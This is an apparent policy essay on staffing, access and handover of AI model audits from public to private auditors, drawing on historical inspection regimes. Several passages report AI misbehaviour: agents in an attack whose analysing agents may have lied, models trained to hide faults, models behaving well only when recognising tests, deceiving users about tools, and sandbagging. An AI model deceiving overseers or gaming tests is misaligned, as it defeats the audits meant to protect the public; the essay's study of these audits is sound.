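These figures are rough estimates. Agencies rarely publish how many people work on audits, so Stein and colleagues often assumed that an office divides its staff equally between its listed tasks. Most of the aviation figure, for example, comes from an office of 5,140 people. Stein and colleagues assigned a third of the staff to a group of tasks that included inspection, then subtracted a fifth for enforcement.

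The highest estimate, which is based on nuclear cybersecurity, is also the weakest. It counts as revenue the roughly $0.36 billion that plants spend on cybersecurity, not what they earn from electricity, and this small denominator makes the ratio of people to revenue high. The arithmetic also seems to be wrong, because 36 people divided by 0.36 is 100, not 67. Correcting it would raise the estimate for AI to 2,500.

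The scaled figures also don't follow the pattern they are supposed to reflect. Public officials do much more of the auditing for medical devices than for the power grid, but scaling from the power grid's ratio gives twice as many AI auditors.

Stein and colleagues acknowledge that revenue is a poor measure of auditors' workload. If AI revenue rose to $250 billion while developers released the same number of models, the aviation ratio would give about 7,200 auditors instead of 720, even though there would be no more models to test.

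For a second estimate, Stein and colleagues asked 11 people from AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profits how many auditors it would take to examine one model within the next few years if the risks were high. They estimated that simple benchmarks would need one to five people for a week. Four kinds of test would each need 10 to 100 people for a month: questioning by experts, tests of the model's dangerous tendencies, studies of how people use it, and studies of its effects on society.

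That makes 40 to 400 months of work per model for those four kinds of test. A country that examined 12 models a year would need 40 to 400 full-time staff. "Hundreds" is a reasonable guess within that range, but a government could use the same evidence to defend a budget several times smaller or larger.

Most current efforts involve relatively few people. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026. Raji and colleagues mention a 2022 bill in Congress that would have given the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, 75 new posts.

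The kind of staff matters as much as the number. Stein and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which inspectors and similar staff make up 98% of the combined inspector and lawyer workforce at the Food and Drug Administration, but only 3% at the FTC. A legislature that gave AI audits to an agency like the FTC would be starting with lawyers who know how to bring a case rather than inspectors who can test a product.

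Engineers are also expensive. In 2024, job sites put the average salary of a deep-learning engineer at $150,000 to $182,000, well above an aircraft engineer's. Stein and colleagues note that public bodies in other industries have built the skills they needed despite competition from private employers. But they add that public bodies may struggle to find rare technical skills quickly. Private auditors can raise salaries faster, though they also compete with AI companies for engineers.

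METR's inquiry suggests that governments may soon be less able to judge what an audit needs by counting staff. Its three investigators had to review about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They couldn't read them all, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis. If all three were present on all six days, they used more than $20,000 of computing per person per day. A public body with a hundred engineers but no such computing budget might have learned less.

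This way of working can make auditors dependent on the model they are investigating. METR's analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR found that the agents made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, and it couldn't rule out that they had lied. Public or private auditors would be safer if they could check such work with a model from a different developer.

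### Access by law and access by agreement

Raji and colleagues found that every established audit system they surveyed gave auditors some way to see confidential information, such as a right to enter the premises or examine the accounts. According to Stein and colleagues, US regulators can get information on demand in aviation, medical devices and nuclear cybersecurity, but only on suspicion in accounting and the power grid. AI auditors have a right to some access but rely on voluntary cooperation for the rest.

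| Auditor | Basis for access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| EU's AI Office | Legal power to demand the model and its source code | No duty to test before release |
| US government's testing centre | Agreements with developers | Either side can seek new terms |
| UK AISI | Developers' cooperation | Developers can decline, or another government can discourage them |
| METR at OpenAI | Terms agreed for a single inquiry | OpenAI limited the scope and could redact |
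| Auditors in Illinois, from 2028 | Developers' legal duty to provide necessary materials | No specific right to test a model |

By May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their testing agreements with the US government to fit President Trump's AI Action Plan, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). A testing programme that rests on agreements can therefore change with a president's priorities, without a vote in Congress.

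Legal powers have limits too, because an official can demand a file only if they know, or can guess, that it exists. METR first received about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. When METR pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI invited the investigators back and supplied almost 1,200 records from a broader search. Nine OpenAI researchers also explained how the data had been put together. A company fighting a legal demand might have handed over the first set and left officials to work out what was missing.

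But the company decides how far to cooperate. METR couldn't question the unreleased model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either, and METR had no power to require access. A commenter on the online version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, with a law requiring it for serious incidents if companies wouldn't agree.

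METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It also wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

Public bodies do not necessarily have stronger access than private auditors. Lawmakers can give private auditors a right to see a developer's records, as Illinois has done, and can leave a public body able only to ask for access, as Britain's experience shows. Classified material is the main exception. For the rest of an audit, a better argument for using a public body is that it can keep its right of access after publishing unwelcome findings.

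### Auditors whom the company neither chooses nor pays

A regulator could combine private auditors' skills with some of the independence of a public body. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private AI auditors and assign them to audits. Developers who opted in would pay fees to support the auditors but wouldn't choose their own. The clearinghouse would also help new auditing firms get started, so that it had more to choose from.

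Suppose the clearinghouse has accredited eight firms and a developer needs an audit of its model's hacking skills. The clearinghouse rules out two firms that have done consulting work for the developer and three that lack the expertise, then draws one of the remaining three by lot. The firm gets the same fee whether or not its report is favorable. It can't win the next job by being lenient, and officials can't easily steer the audit to a friend.

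The draw works only if several firms are qualified. If only one firm has the expertise and security clearances to test whether a model can help with biological weapons, the clearinghouse has nobody else to assign, and the developer knows in advance who the auditor will be. A public team could run these tests instead, or the government could appoint academics. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a list of accredited experts, with contracts already agreed, to speed up appointments.

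Pooled fees also protect auditors less in a small industry. No single plant mattered much to a scheme with 233 plants, but if five developers contribute equally to a voluntary pool, each provides a fifth of the money. A developer unhappy with a harsh report could leave, so the clearinghouse would have a reason to keep it content. Compulsory fees or public money would solve this, although public money would give politicians more influence. Stein and colleagues recommend a mix of public funding and industry fees for both government testers and outside auditors.

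The clearinghouse would be a federal body, so it could face the partisan pressure that the Federation of American Scientists fears at other agencies. A president who wanted to protect a company might influence which auditors got accredited, even if a computer made the draw. Published criteria for accreditation would make such interference easier to spot.

A public body could also do the rechecks. Suppose private firms audit 12 models a year and a government team, with a legal right to the same access, repeats three of the audits, chosen at random. The firms wouldn't know in advance which audits the team would repeat. By the experts' estimates, repeating all four demanding kinds of test would take 10 to 100 staff, a quarter of what the government would need to do all 12 audits itself.

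Until a standard exists, the government team would need to see each firm's prompts, tools and computing budget as well as its verdict. The team could then repeat the firm's test before running its own. If the repeat gave a different result, the team should ask whether the firm's report was careless or dishonest. If the repeat gave the same result but the government's method found a danger the firm had missed, the firm may have been honest, and the better method would be worth writing down for everyone to use.

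## What happened when regulators handed inspection to others

In several older industries, regulators have handed inspection work to private auditors. Stein and colleagues describe a sequence in which officials learn from years of access, standards follow, and private auditors then take over some of the work. If that sequence is typical, a government that audits AI now is also preparing to do less of the auditing later.

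Of the industries below, only radio equipment clearly went through all three stages, although Stein and colleagues credit its standards to companies sharing what they knew. In the other industries, private inspectors came first, officials stayed involved, or the inspected company's own staff took over the work.

### Steamboats: inspection before anyone knew what to test

In the 1830s, the boilers on American steamboats often exploded, and nobody was sure why. One popular theory was that the water broke down into hydrogen, which then blew up. Congress required inspections anyway. Its *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, which became law in July 1838, directed federal judges to appoint skilled inspectors with no financial interest in making steam engines. The inspectors had to examine each boiler every six months and give their "opinion" on whether it was "sound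 and fit for use". The Act specified no test, and the boat's owner paid each inspector $5.

The law seems to have achieved little. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) found that it had no measurable effect on explosions or deaths. Inspectors depended on fees from the owners for their pay, and their inspections were often perfunctory or even fraudulent. Even a careful visual inspection of a boiler was of little use without a pressure test.

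The government learned what to test largely through research. Between 1831 and 1836 it paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to run experiments, including some that blew up boilers in a quarry. The researchers disproved the hydrogen theory and showed that a boiler could explode without a sudden rise in pressure. Few people on the rivers read their report, which had a separate print run of only 500 copies. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a new report that included long extracts from the first.

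Three years later, the U.S. Congress wrote a standard into law. A new high-pressure boiler 42 inches across, made of good iron at least a quarter of an inch thick, could work at no more than 110 pounds per square inch. Inspectors rated other high-pressure boilers by comparing their strength with this boiler's. Every year they filled each boiler with water and raised the pressure to one and a half times its working limit, so a boiler rated at 80 pounds had to withstand 120.

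Under the 1852 Act, an inspector who refused a certificate had to give written reasons, and the owner could appeal. Nine supervising inspectors, on government salaries, met at least once a year to agree on common rules and settle differences between local boards.

This law probably worked. The main estimate by Langlois and colleagues implies that it cut explosions per mile travelled by about 65%. However, they had only eight years of data after the change, and the explosion rate had already fallen by about 90% since 1825. Pumps that kept boilers full while a boat was docked had also spread shortly before the law passed. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal regulation.

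Officials could also back the wrong technology. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) presents the Evans safety guard, which the Treasury Department introduced on steamboats, as a failure of "scientific technology".

The steamboat case therefore supports the first half of the sequence better than the second. The government learned, then wrote a standard, but its own inspectors kept doing the inspections until the Second World War, when the Coast Guard, another public body, took over their work.

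### Factory boilers: insurers came first

The steamboat laws did not cover boilers in factories, where private inspection developed first. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866 and inspected the boilers it insured. It had to pay when one exploded, so it had good reason to find faults. According to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*, the company had its own construction standards by 1888, and boiler manufacturers adopted them the following year.

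Some states and cities also inspected boilers, but their laws required only the water-pressure test. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* reported that private inspectors were finding badly corroded boilers in places that enforced annual public inspections. One inspector tapped a plate with a hammer and broke a hole through it. The report seems to draw on an insurer's own figures, and insurers had a commercial reason to criticize public inspection. Still, the weakness it describes is plausible, because public inspectors could all apply the same test and reach the same verdict while missing the corrosion.

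Insurers' inspectors could also miss defects. In an 1897 account reprinted by Farm Collector, they blamed a fatal explosion on a crack hidden where two plates overlapped, and said they had found several similar cases. In March 1905, a boiler with overlapping seams exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people. An insurer had inspected the boiler since it was new, most recently in December 1904, when it seemed to be in good condition. Investigators later found a crack in one of the seams. More frequent inspections of the same kind would probably not have helped, because the boiler's design hid such cracks.

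Massachusetts responded with a law in 1907 and a short set of rules from a Board of Boiler Rules. These limited the pressure in cast-iron systems to 25 pounds per square inch, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, an article from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). ASME, a private professional society, then wrote a national code. Some manufacturers opposed its pressure limits, and several railroad managers wanted different inspection requirements. *Invention & Technology* notes that the chairman of ASME's code committee had served on the Massachusetts board. Some of what the state had learned therefore probably passed into the code. The first edition, dated 1914 and published in 1915, had 114 pages.

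Even after a good code was available, states at first kept their own rules. Brennan quotes an industry official who had seen a boiler with 22 different stamps of approval. In 1919, state inspection officials formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors to promote "one code, one inspector, and one stamp".

According to ASME, 49 states have written parts of the code into law. Insurers' inspectors do much of the checking, but the states control who may inspect. Under the Kansas Legislature's *Insurance company inspectors* (2023), the state certifies insurers' inspectors who hold a National Board commission, and they must then inspect every boiler their company insures. A part of the code reproduced by the Wisconsin Legislature requires inspectors to have passed a written examination under the rules of a state or Canadian province.

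States divide inspections between officials and insurers in different ways. The Montana Legislature's *Special boiler inspectors* (2013) allows officials to accept insurers' reports as equivalent to their own. In Tennessee, state inspectors still make the first inspection of newly installed vessels, according to the Tennessee Department of Labor's *Can Deputy state Inspectors or Special insurance Inspectors perform the same certificate*, so officials continue to see new equipment while insurers do routine checks.

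The worst documented abuse of this system involved the interpretation of the code. In 1971, a small company called Hydrolevel won an important customer from the leading maker of a boiler safety device. One of that maker's vice-presidents was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the relevant rules. ASCE's *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011) explains that he and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, an executive at the Hartford insurance company.

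The company then sent ASME a question about devices like Hydrolevel's. The chairman drafted a reply that in effect called them unsafe. ASME sent it on its letterhead, and the company's salesmen showed it to customers. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held ASME liable under competition law, partly because ASME was best placed to prevent such abuse. The Department of Justice (1970) had earlier sued ASME and the National Board, alleging that their rules unreasonably kept out foreign boilers. The people who interpret a private code can decide which products sell when that code has the force of law.

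The boiler case is encouraging for supporters of private auditing, because private inspectors did useful work before a national standard existed. But Hartford insured the boilers it inspected, so it lost money when its inspectors made mistakes. An AI auditor whose client's model causes a disaster would usually lose much less than the victims.

### Radio equipment: handing over the clear cases

The FCC's *Streamlining the Equipment Authorization Process* (1999) let private bodies certify radio equipment that manufacturers could not approve themselves. By then, the FCC already had limits and test methods in writing. It had also just allowed manufacturers to approve many simpler devices themselves, which it expected to roughly halve the applications it received.

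The certifiers took over reviewing test results and issuing certificates. They had to be accredited for both certification and testing, and manufacturers could not become certifiers. They also had to send the FCC an electronic copy of every application they approved. A manufacturer could choose its certifier and might pick the fastest, so the FCC planned to move staff from approvals to enforcement.

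The FCC kept the power to write the rules and review any certifier's decision, and it proposed to keep deciding exemptions and unclear cases itself. By June 2000, about 18 months after deciding to let private bodies certify devices, the FCC had announced 13 certifiers in *Designation of Telecommunication Certification Bodies* (2000). Since 2015 private bodies have issued all the certificates, but they must consult the FCC before approving certain kinds of device.

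The FCC removed the detailed technical criteria for telephone equipment from its rules but kept the principle that the equipment must not cause any of four specified harms to the telephone network. Private bodies could then update the technical details, while the FCC still decided which harms the criteria had to prevent.

The main problem to emerge so far has been who owns or controls the inspectors, rather than how they measure radio waves. The FCC (2025) requires certifiers, laboratories and accreditors to certify that no prohibited entity owns or controls them, and to report any holdings of 5% or more. By April 2026, the FCC (2026) had withdrawn or refused recognition for 23 laboratories that it considered a threat to national security.

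These laboratories may have measured power accurately. The people who designed the handover worried mainly about interference and about whether certifiers were competent and commercially independent. Foreign control of a laboratory became a central concern only later. A regulator can therefore guard against one risk when it hands over inspection and find decades later that it has created another.

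### Aircraft: what the regulator did not know

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let qualified private individuals make some safety findings on its behalf. Under rules from 2005, it can also authorise whole companies to do this, and it authorised Boeing in 2009. Boeing then selected employees who checked its designs for the FAA while remaining on Boeing's payroll. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 of these employees.

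Aircraft certification standards were among the most developed in any industry. The FAA and Boeing divided the approval of the 737 MAX into certification plans, each covering part of the aircraft. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 plans to Boeing, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general.

The MAX had new flight-control software, MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input and relied on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight and raised the limit on each movement of the horizontal tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not.

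In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. But US accident investigators found that its simulator tests had not included the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off.

Delegation made it easier for the FAA to miss the danger. In a 2016 Boeing survey obtained by U.S. House investigators, 39% of responding employees who acted for the FAA reported feeling undue pressure. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing also admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

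FAA officials also made serious mistakes. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Direct public inspection would not have guaranteed a better decision, even though it would have removed Boeing's influence over the inspectors.

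Congress kept delegation but limited it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The Act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, gives the FAA a say over which of their employees act on its behalf, and penalises managers who interfere with those employees. Before it delegates certain findings on critical systems, the FAA must check assumptions about how pilots will react.

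The FAA took back from Boeing the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX in 2019, and did the same for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025, it let Boeing resume part of this work, with the two issuing certificates in alternate weeks. This lets FAA officials compare Boeing's checks with their own.

### Medical devices and company accounts

In the 1990s, the European Union replaced separate national approval systems for medical devices with a common one. Manufacturers chose and paid a state-designated notified body to assess their higher-risk products. General requirements and many technical standards already existed, so the notified bodies did not have to decide from scratch what a safe device was.

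The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical material. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined the company's business records or ordered tests of the implants, according to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, after doctors reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had the implants.

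Existing laboratory tests could have identified the wrong silicone, so immature standards were not the problem. The Court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, inspect devices or examine business records unless they had evidence that something was wrong. The auditor could therefore follow the normal procedure and still see only what the company had prepared.

Regulation (EU) 2017/745 closed several of these gaps. Notified bodies must make at least one unannounced visit every five years and test samples of the product. Experts from the Commission and other countries help assess the notified bodies, and independent panels review the evidence for some of the riskiest implants.

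Raising the requirements also reduced the number of auditors. Too few notified bodies qualified in time to reassess all the devices on the market, and in 2023 the EU extended the transition to as late as 2028 to avoid device shortages. A regulator that tightens the requirements for private auditors may have to leave older approvals in place because nobody else can do the reassessments.

The US Food and Drug Administration handed over much less. Since 1997, the law has let accredited private reviewers assess applications for some low- and moderate-risk devices, but the reviewers only make a recommendation and the agency decides. The law originally excluded permanent implants, so a product like PIP's would not have qualified. Outside review saved little time because the agency often repeated the work, and in 2017 the agency agreed to work towards ending routine repetition.

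A similar failure occurred in financial auditing, where private auditors had worked for decades. US companies followed detailed accounting rules, and the auditing profession largely supervised itself. The energy company Enron, which collapsed in December 2001, had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services in 2000. Enron had hidden debts in partnerships that it left out of its accounts, and some of these partnerships did not meet even the lenient rules for leaving them out. In 2002, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to write auditing standards, inspect auditors and punish misconduct. Congress also banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Private firms still carry out the audits, and the companies they audit still choose and pay them.

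### What moved and what came back

Steamboat inspection stayed public, so the table covers the other five cases.

| Case | Standards at the start of private inspection | Work done privately | What government kept | Later correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory boilers | Few and local | Inspection, later the code as well | Legal force of the code, approval of inspectors | Courts punished misuse of the code |
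| Radio equipment | Written limits and test methods | Review of results, certificates | Rules, enforcement, final review | Checks on who owns laboratories |
| Aircraft | Extensive | Many safety findings, by the maker's own staff | Approval of the overall design | Some powers withdrawn, closer control of staff |
| European medical devices | General requirements and many product standards | Inspection, certificates | Designation of auditors, action on unsafe products | Surprise visits, joint checks on auditors |
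| Company accounts | Detailed by the time of Enron | Audits, and most supervision of auditors | Power to penalise companies | Public oversight of auditors |

The failures in aviation, medical devices and accounting happened despite mature standards. In each case, the private inspectors depended on the company they inspected, and the public body saw too little of their work. Raji and colleagues found that nearly all the audit systems they surveyed had specific standards, which suggests that good and bad systems alike usually have them.

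Governments also rarely took back all the work. They took back specific powers, such as issuing certificates for the 737 MAX, or checked the auditors more closely. They could do this quickly only if they still had capable staff. The FAA could resume issuing certificates because it employed people who knew how to inspect an aircraft, whereas the EU had to wait for notified bodies to qualify.

The histories only partly support the idea that officials must inspect first so that they can learn. The knowledge behind the 1852 steamboat law came largely from laboratory experiments, and insurers learned much about factory boilers. In the more successful cases, knowledge had a way to reach whoever wrote the rules. A government that audited AI models but kept its methods secret would learn a lot without necessarily making a later handover easier.

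### Something new in a mature field

MCAS was new software in an industry with thousands of pages of standards. Those standards were mature for most of the aircraft but inadequate for MCAS. Engineers had rules for analysing a failure, but the result depended on how pilots would react to a system they had not been told about.

The FCC had anticipated this difficulty when it proposed to keep certifying equipment itself where the rules were missing or unclear. Its outside certifiers also had to show that they could recognise when a rule needed interpretation. This arrangement works only if someone admits that the product is new. House investigators found that Boeing staff had worried in 2013 that calling MCAS a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training, and that they preferred to describe it as an extension of an existing system.

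If a new model needed a public audit but an update needed only a private one, an AI developer would be similarly tempted to call a powerful new agent an update. Officials would therefore need enough information to classify the system themselves, such as what it can do, which tools it has and how much it has changed since the last audit.

Experienced public auditors can also have trouble assessing new technology. The Food and Drug Administration has long experience with medical devices, but Raji and colleagues report that it has struggled to assess those that use AI and has largely relied on companies' own tests on limited past data.

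### Failures leave better records

These cases may make private inspection look worse than it is. A crash or a scandal leads to court judgments, official inquiries and new laws, but boilers that operate safely don't prompt inquiries. Brennan reports that manufacturers register about 1.8 million boilers and other pressure vessels with the National Board each year, and most of them never appear in a history of inspection.

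The same bias affects judgments of public inspectors, whose successes are just as easy to overlook. It can also hide failures that harm people slowly or that nobody traces back to a product.

A record of failures alone can be misleading. Langlois and colleagues divided steamboat explosions by the number of miles people travelled and found that travel had been getting safer since the 1820s. Congress passed its steamboat safety laws amid public anger over deadly explosions, and a list of those disasters would suggest that travel was becoming more dangerous.

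## How to tell when a handover is safe, and how to stage it

Illinois and California's rules for private auditors start in 2028 and 2029, whether or not the auditors are ready. A regulator could instead announce what private auditors must show before they take over a piece of work, and then check whether they have.

Four conditions matter most for a safe handover. Separate auditors should reach the same verdict on the same system. Private auditors should find deliberately planted faults as often as the public body does. Verdicts should predict what happens after a model's release. Whoever maintains the standard should revise it as fast as the technology changes.

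### Agreement between auditors

In autumn 2024 the American, British and Singaporean government institutes each tested the same open model, Llama-3.1 405B, on a benchmark of primary-school maths problems. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the first scores as 89.9% in Singapore, 94.8% in Britain and 96.4% in the United States. The teams compared their code and found that they had set different limits on answer length and used different methods to extract the final answers. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

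On a reading test, the three teams deliberately wrote their own instructions for the model, and the scores ranged from 73.3% to 82.7%. With a threshold of 80%, one institute would have placed the model above it and two below. These were simple benchmarks with known answers, and safety judgments leave much more room for disagreement. The problem has continued since the pilot. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that the research group Epoch AI found that changing only the software around a model can move its score on a programming benchmark by up to 15 percentage points.

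A regulator could measure agreement by giving two auditors the same system and collecting each verdict before either sees the other's. The sample would have to include unsafe systems. If 98 systems in 100 are safe, two auditors who approve everything without looking will agree every time.

Auditors may also agree because they have the same blind spots. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites a study of nine AI judges from seven model families, whose nine votes together were only about as informative as two independent ones. It also describes an experiment in which programmers separately wrote 27 versions of a program to one specification, and the versions failed together far more often than chance would suggest. Auditors who trained at the same few firms and rely on the same AI tools could all miss the same danger.

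### Planted faults

The regulator can look for shared blind spots by planting a fault and seeing who finds it. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) recommend mixing test cases into ordinary work, a practice from forensic laboratories. Staff don't know which cases are tests, so the results show how they normally perform.

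*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a first collection of planted faults for AI. It consists of 56 language models trained to have hidden faults, such as secret political loyalties, and to avoid admitting them. An AI auditor examined each model and had ten guesses at the fault. It identified the fault in 35.5% of runs through ordinary conversation, and in 58% with the best additional tool.

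The AI auditor's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the fault. With the best tool, it found more than 80% of the faults in models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions. The tool hardly helped with models that had learned the behaviour from examples and were then trained most strongly not to confess. A regulator could therefore make the exam easy or hard by accident, so a fixed pass mark would be a poor measure of a team's skill. Giving public and private teams the same faults and comparing their results is more informative. The AI auditor also ran on a fairly small model, so these results don't show how well a team of human experts would do.

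### Verdicts that come true

Auditors could agree with one another and find every planted fault, yet still be wrong about how models behave in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour.

OpenAI has tested one way to make better predictions. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real user conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply. They counted how often the new model misbehaved in each of 20 ways, such as deceiving users about the tools it had used. After the release, they compared these results with the same counts from real traffic.

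When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's older tests on the categories both covered. But for GPT-5.4 it did no better overall than assuming each rate would stay unchanged from the previous model. It also estimated the rate of one kind of cheating at 1.7 per 100,000 replies, when the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

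A regulator could ask auditors for forecasts of this kind and score them after each release. Private auditors might not need the developer's records, because Williams and colleagues got weaker but still useful predictions from public collections of conversations. The approach works for misbehaviour that turns up regularly among a million conversations, but it is much less useful for rare disasters such as a biological attack.

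### Standards that keep up

Leading developers release a new model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues. But Europe's first harmonised standard for high-risk AI took more than three years, and the government institutes' network took about 20 months from its founding to complete its first guidance on best practice, in July 2026.

The useful measure is how long auditors keep using a test after someone has shown that it no longer works. Suppose researchers discover in March that new models recognise a standard test and behave well only while taking it. If a corrected version comes into use in September, a developer that releases a model every two months will have released about three under the broken test. The standard's owners could shorten the gap by suspending the test at once and letting auditors use a provisional one. If they can't do either within one release cycle,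 the public body should keep responsibility for that test.

### Weighing the saving against the harm

A private auditor who misses more than a public one may still be worth using if the audit is much cheaper or quicker. For a single audit, a regulator can estimate the harm that the switch would add:

extra expected harm = (private miss rate − public miss rate) × share of unsafe systems × loss

The miss rate is the share of unsafe systems that an auditor approves. The loss is the average harm an unsafe system causes once it reaches the public. The regulator should hand over the audit if the saving in cost and delay exceeds the extra expected harm.

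Suppose, with invented numbers, that a private audit costs $3 million less than a public one, private auditors miss 20% of unsafe systems, the public body misses 10%, and 2% of systems are unsafe. Switching to private auditors then lets through one more unsafe system in every 500 audits. If each one causes a loss of $1 billion, the extra expected harm is $2 million per audit, so the regulator should hand over the work. If the loss is $10 billion, the extra expected harm is $20 million per audit, and the regulator should keep the work. The break-even point is a loss of $1.5 billion, not far above Illinois's threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is $1 billion in property damage.

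The rule assumes that developers behave the same way whoever audits them. In Gujarat, factories polluted less once their auditors began to report honestly, so developers could also take less care under weaker auditing. If that raised the share of unsafe systems from 2% to 3%, private auditors would miss an unsafe system in 0.6% of audits, compared with 0.2% for the public body. If each missed system caused a $1 billion loss, the extra harm would average $4 million per audit, and the handover would no longer be worthwhile.

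Developers and taxpayers would receive most of the saving, while outsiders would bear much of the harm. An auditor under contract to save money also has an interest in a low figure for the loss. Both are reasons for an accountable public authority to choose that figure and publish it.

### Too few models to measure a miss rate

The rule depends on miss rates, which are hard to measure. If an auditor misses 5% of faults, the chance that it finds all of *n* planted faults is 0.95ⁿ, assuming the faults are independent. That chance falls below 5% when *n* reaches 59. A regulator therefore needs at least 59 planted faults, with no misses, to be 95% confident that the auditor's miss rate is below 5%. If the auditor misses one, the regulator needs 93.

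*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same kind of arithmetic to tests of the models themselves. A model has to get through 299 independent trials without a harmful answer before a tester can rule out a harm rate of 1% with the same confidence.

Real audits won't supply these numbers. If five developers each released a model every two months, 30 would appear each year. If 2% were unsafe, the regulator would see fewer than one unsafe model a year, and would need about a century to learn how auditors performed on 59 of them.

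Planted faults are quicker, but good ones are scarce. The 56 models in AuditBench contain only 14 different faults, each planted in four ways, so they provide much less evidence than 56 unrelated faults would. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which tested one team of auditors on ten specially prepared models, concludes that a game of this size can't produce a detection rate.

The shortage matters most where the potential loss is largest. In the example with a $10 billion loss, the regulator should hand over only if private auditors' miss rate is less than 1.5 percentage points above the public body's. If both teams miss about one fault in ten, each would need to examine roughly 3,000 planted faults before the regulator could estimate the difference that precisely. The number would be smaller if both teams tended to miss the same faults, but still far more than are available now.

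Small samples are better at exposing bad auditors than at confirming good ones. An auditor who misses 20% of faults has an 89% chance of missing at least one in a test of ten. A regulator could therefore start by testing firms on ten faults, turn away those that do badly, and let the others begin on work where a mistake would do less harm.

### Which audits to hand over first

That suggests first handing over the work that Stein and colleagues would leave to private auditors (governance audits, most security audits and simple benchmarks), because a second team can repeat much of it with few resources. Grey-box and white-box tests for critical risks would come later.

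Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues divide the work more finely in the Oxford report *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, which shares some authors with Stein's paper. They consider who should create the tests, a step that comes before running them. Some of their criteria concern the risk: what expertise it calls for, whether the work needs classified information, how urgent it is, and whose incentives favour preventing the harm. Others concern the method, such as how much model access it needs, what it costs, what technical skill it takes, and how easily an outsider could verify that the finished test works.

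To apply these criteria, the regulator first identifies who is capable of creating the test, then looks among them for whoever could do so quickly and with enough independence. If the best candidate has a conflict of interest, the regulator asks whether it would notice if the test didn't work, and how long that would take. In the report's examples, this process leads to different answers for two tests of the same danger.

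| What the test examines | What the work needs | Who should create it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons | Possibly classified information, almost full access to the model | Public body |
| Whether a model helps people use public information to make biological weapons, studied with human volunteers | Experts in biology, little access to the model | Third parties with public funding, perhaps also developers |
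| Whether a model helps with cyberattacks, using black-box tests | Security experts, little access to the model | The same |

Thurnherr and colleagues rate the standardisation of the cyberattack test as low, but they would still involve third parties rather than leave everything to government until standards mature. Those third parties would work with public funding, and they would supply a test rather than judge a particular model. Neither safeguard applies when a company hires its own auditor to approve a release.

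The most useful of these criteria for deciding when to hand over is how easily the public body could detect a bad test or a careless audit. Level of access is a rougher guide. In AuditBench, the AI auditor did better with the best black-box tools than with any tool for inspecting the model's internals, so a regulator shouldn't assume that black-box work is easy or that deeper access guarantees a better result.

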